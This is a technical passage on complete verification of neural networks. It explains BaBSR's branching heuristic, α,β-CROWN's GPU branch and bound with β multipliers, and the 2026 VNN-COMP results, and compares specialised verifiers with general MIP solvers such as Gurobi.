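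MIPplanet normally gets its constants from LP bounds, but computing these for every neuron takes a long time in a large network. For the MNIST networks, Bunel and colleagues therefore gave it the same bounds as BaBSR, the tighter of the interval and Wong–Kolter bounds. Both methods start with the same bounds, so the results mainly compare how each one chooses its splits and what it recomputes afterwards. BaBSR updates its neuron bounds after every split.

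The test does not show how well a general solver would have done with LP bounds, which Tjeng and colleagues computed for a network of the same design. ERAN also gives Gurobi mixed-integer programs, but its bounds take longer to compute and may be tighter. It beat MIPplanet on the full network, which suggests that better bounds might have helped, but it did worst of the three on the reduced network.

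BaBSR's lead on the reduced network shrank as the properties got harder. Bunel and colleagues suspect that its branching rule becomes unreliable after many splits. On the full network, each linear program took so much longer to solve that BaBSR could explore at most a tenth as many branches, which may have been too few for this weakness to appear. With a longer time limit, its lead might have shrunk there too.

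### How BaBSR chooses a neuron to split

BaBSR scores all the unstable ReLUs in one backward pass from y towards the inputs, using the Wong–Kolter lines. Suppose a neuron appears in the lower bound on y with the coefficient −k, so that its upper line applies. This line can overestimate the neuron's output by as much as the height of the triangle, and fixing the neuron on or off removes the error. For a neuron without a bias, the score is

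k × (−ul)/(u − l)

If the neuron has a bias, fixing the neuron as on or off also changes a constant in the bound. BaBSR estimates the total change in the bound for each case and uses the absolute value of the smaller change as the neuron's score. It then splits on the neuron with the highest score.

The score is quick to compute because it leaves out how a split affects the rest of the network. This can mislead it. Take the example network with y = 2 − c and the interval bounds −3 ≤ z ≤ 5. The neurons a and b each have k = 5/8 and a triangle of height 2, so each scores 1.25. For c, the estimated change is 3 if it is on and 0 if it is off, so its score is 0. The rule would therefore split on a or b, although only a split on c proves the property. Fixing a removes an error of 1.25, but the terms with s then no longer cancel, which can lower the bound by the same 1.25. (BaBSR itself would not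 need to split here, because the Wong–Kolter bounds on z already prove the property.)

Bunel and colleagues designed the TwinStream networks so that the neurons in a layer are strongly correlated. Fixing one neuron then changes the possible ranges of many others, which makes BaBSR's score a poor guide to which neuron to split, and BaBSR did badly. reluBaB also did badly, because recomputing all neuron bounds with linear programs after each split took too long. A compromise that recomputes only one layer's bounds with linear programs did better than either, but MIPplanet did best.

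MIPplanet presumably used its usual LP bounds on these small networks, while BaBSR used only bounds that are quicker to compute. MIPplanet's success may so be due as much to its bounds as to Gurobi's search. The networks are also artificial, and Bunel and colleagues expect MIPplanet to have trouble with larger networks of this kind.

### α,β-CROWN: branch and bound on a GPU

By 2020, linear programs had become the main bottleneck for specialised verifiers, according to Bunel and colleagues. α,β-CROWN, which a team at the University of Illinois leads, replaces them with bound propagation. A typical run has these steps:

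1. An attack such as PGD looks for a counterexample.
2. α-CROWN computes bounds on the hidden neurons and on y, and improves the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent. If the lower bound on y is positive, the property holds.
3. If the network is small, the verifier can give Gurobi a mixed-integer program with these bounds as constants.
4. Otherwise, it starts branch and bound. It splits either the input box or unstable ReLUs, and the GPU computes a bound on y for many cases at once.
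5. It discards every case with a positive bound and splits the others again. Cutting planes and clipping, both described earlier, tighten the bounds along the way.

The search ends when no cases are left, when the verifier finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. Once every unstable ReLU in a case has been fixed, the network is linear in that case. Zhou and colleagues note in their BICCOS paper that a bound still negative at that point leads to a counterexample.

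The β in the name stands for multipliers that bring the splits into bound propagation. Suppose y = 1 + a/2, where a = max(s, 0) and s lies between −4 and 4. In the case where a is on, a = s and y = 1 + s/2. If the verifier minimises this over the whole box, it gets −1, at s = −4. But s is never negative in this case, so for any β ≥ 0

y ≥ 1 + s/2 − βs

With β = 1/2, the terms with s cancel and the bound is 1. Each split has its own multiplier, which the verifier improves together with the slopes, so the bound on y takes each split into account without an LP solver. Complete clipping uses BaBSR's score to choose the hidden neurons whose bounds it tightens.

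In Zhou and colleagues' tests on the aircraft networks, α,β-CROWN with relaxed clipping processed about 17,000 cases per second. MIPplanet processed about 60 per second in 2020. Much of this difference is due to hardware. The cases are also not equivalent, because bound propagation may return a looser bound than the LP relaxation and therefore need more splits.

α,β-CROWN can also verify networks with other nonlinear functions. A component called GenBaB splits the range of a neuron's input at values other than zero, which is useful for smooth activation functions, where the on/off distinction does not exist.

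### Results of the verification competition

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2025, as Zhou and colleagues note in the Clip-and-Verify paper. Eight teams took part that year, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it won again, against 12 other tools.

The regular track, the main part of the 2026 competition, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the highest possible total is 2,400. The next table shows the results for the first four tools and Bright, which came seventh, along with what Ladner and colleagues report about each tool's use of general solvers.

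| Tool | Points | Properties solved | General solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | Gurobi, for mixed-integer programs on smaller networks |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | Gurobi, for mixed-integer programs among other methods |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | Gurobi, for linear programs |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | Gurobi, for mixed-integer programs in some branches |

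α,β-CROWN also came first in the extended track, with the maximum of 600 points for six further benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound, as they did the year before. A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The leading tools differ little on small networks and much more on large image classifiers:

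| Benchmark | Properties | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Image generators | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 |

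The limit for each aircraft property was 116 seconds, so three tools now solve all of these properties within two minutes each.

The last benchmark contains image classifiers trained for provable robustness. Before choosing its 60 properties, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of them (5%), and on 14% for the hardest of the six networks. The benchmark deliberately includes some of the properties that timed out.

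SuperSimple, intended as a baseline, gives an idea of how much branching contributes. It runs PGD and then bound propagation, including α-CROWN, but never splits a problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not many fewer than α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Branching explains only part of this difference, because SuperSimple also took part in fewer benchmarks, and some benchmarks leave out properties that simple bounds can prove.

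These results do not show how a general solver would do by itself, because none of the 13 entries simply encodes the whole network and leaves the search to a MIP solver. The developers could tune their tools' settings for the benchmarks, so a user with a new type of network may get worse results. NeuralSAT's developers, however, say that their tool needs no tuning.

### Where general solvers are still used

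Three of the tools in the first competition table use a MIP solver for part of their work. α,β-CROWN uses one for smaller networks, where the solver's search has a good chance of finishing. Bright can pass individual branches of its search to Gurobi. Passing a branch makes sense once earlier splits have left few unstable ReLUs, though Bright's developers do not specify when it does this.

MIP solvers can also supply specialised verifiers with cuts and neuron bounds. Clip-and-Verify proved 90% of the properties in the 2022 oval benchmark whether its cuts came from a MIP solver or from BICCOS. ERAN refines neuron bounds by solving mixed-integer programs, as Sosnin and Tsay did for their controllers.

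Flexibility is a strong argument for a general solver. In a mixed-integer program, the user can add any linear constraint on the inputs, outputs and hidden neurons. The competition's original file format could not express a condition that involved both inputs and outputs. One benchmark required such a condition to test whether a taxiing aircraft's controller stays close to a linear function of its inputs, so its designers added a shortcut connection that copies the inputs to the output layer.

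Another benchmark comes from a database system in which one network chooses which of several others to run. The designers trained a single larger network to replace them, because verifiers could not easily handle that choice. A mixed-integer program can represent it with 0/1 variables, so the user can verify the original system.

This advantage is getting smaller. VNN-LIB 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, allows linear constraints and properties that involve several networks or several copies of one. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track require it. Only six tools are ranked in that track, but α,β-CROWN had the top score on every benchmark.

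General solvers also suit cases where the network is only one part of a larger optimisation problem. For example, one of Sosnin and Tsay's programs also encodes the controller that the network imitates. ElAraby and colleagues' program chooses which neurons to remove, so knowing the sign of a single output would not be enough.

Verifying a neural controller doesn't always require a general solver. The safety certificate benchmark combines the controller, the system it controls and the safety constraints into a single network. Three specialised tools solved all 12 of its properties. α,β-CROWN also proved the quadrotor controllers stable.

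General solvers are less flexible with functions that are not piecewise linear. One competition benchmark checks whether a network's plan for a power grid obeys physical laws that contain sines and cosines, which the ReLU encoding cannot represent exactly. Bunel and colleagues point out that branch and bound needs only a way to compute bounds, so it also works with functions that the mixed-integer encoding does not cover.

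The main argument for specialised verifiers is that they can handle larger networks. Tjeng and colleagues did use a general solver on a network with 107,496 ReLUs, but few of these were unstable.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and, in its standard design, about 13.6 million ReLUs. α,β-CROWN could not have reached its total of 2,344 points without scoring on every benchmark, so it must have solved at least one of the 18 VGG16 properties. This does not show that it can prove such a network robust in general, because some of these properties allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values, and a tool can also earn points by finding counterexamples.
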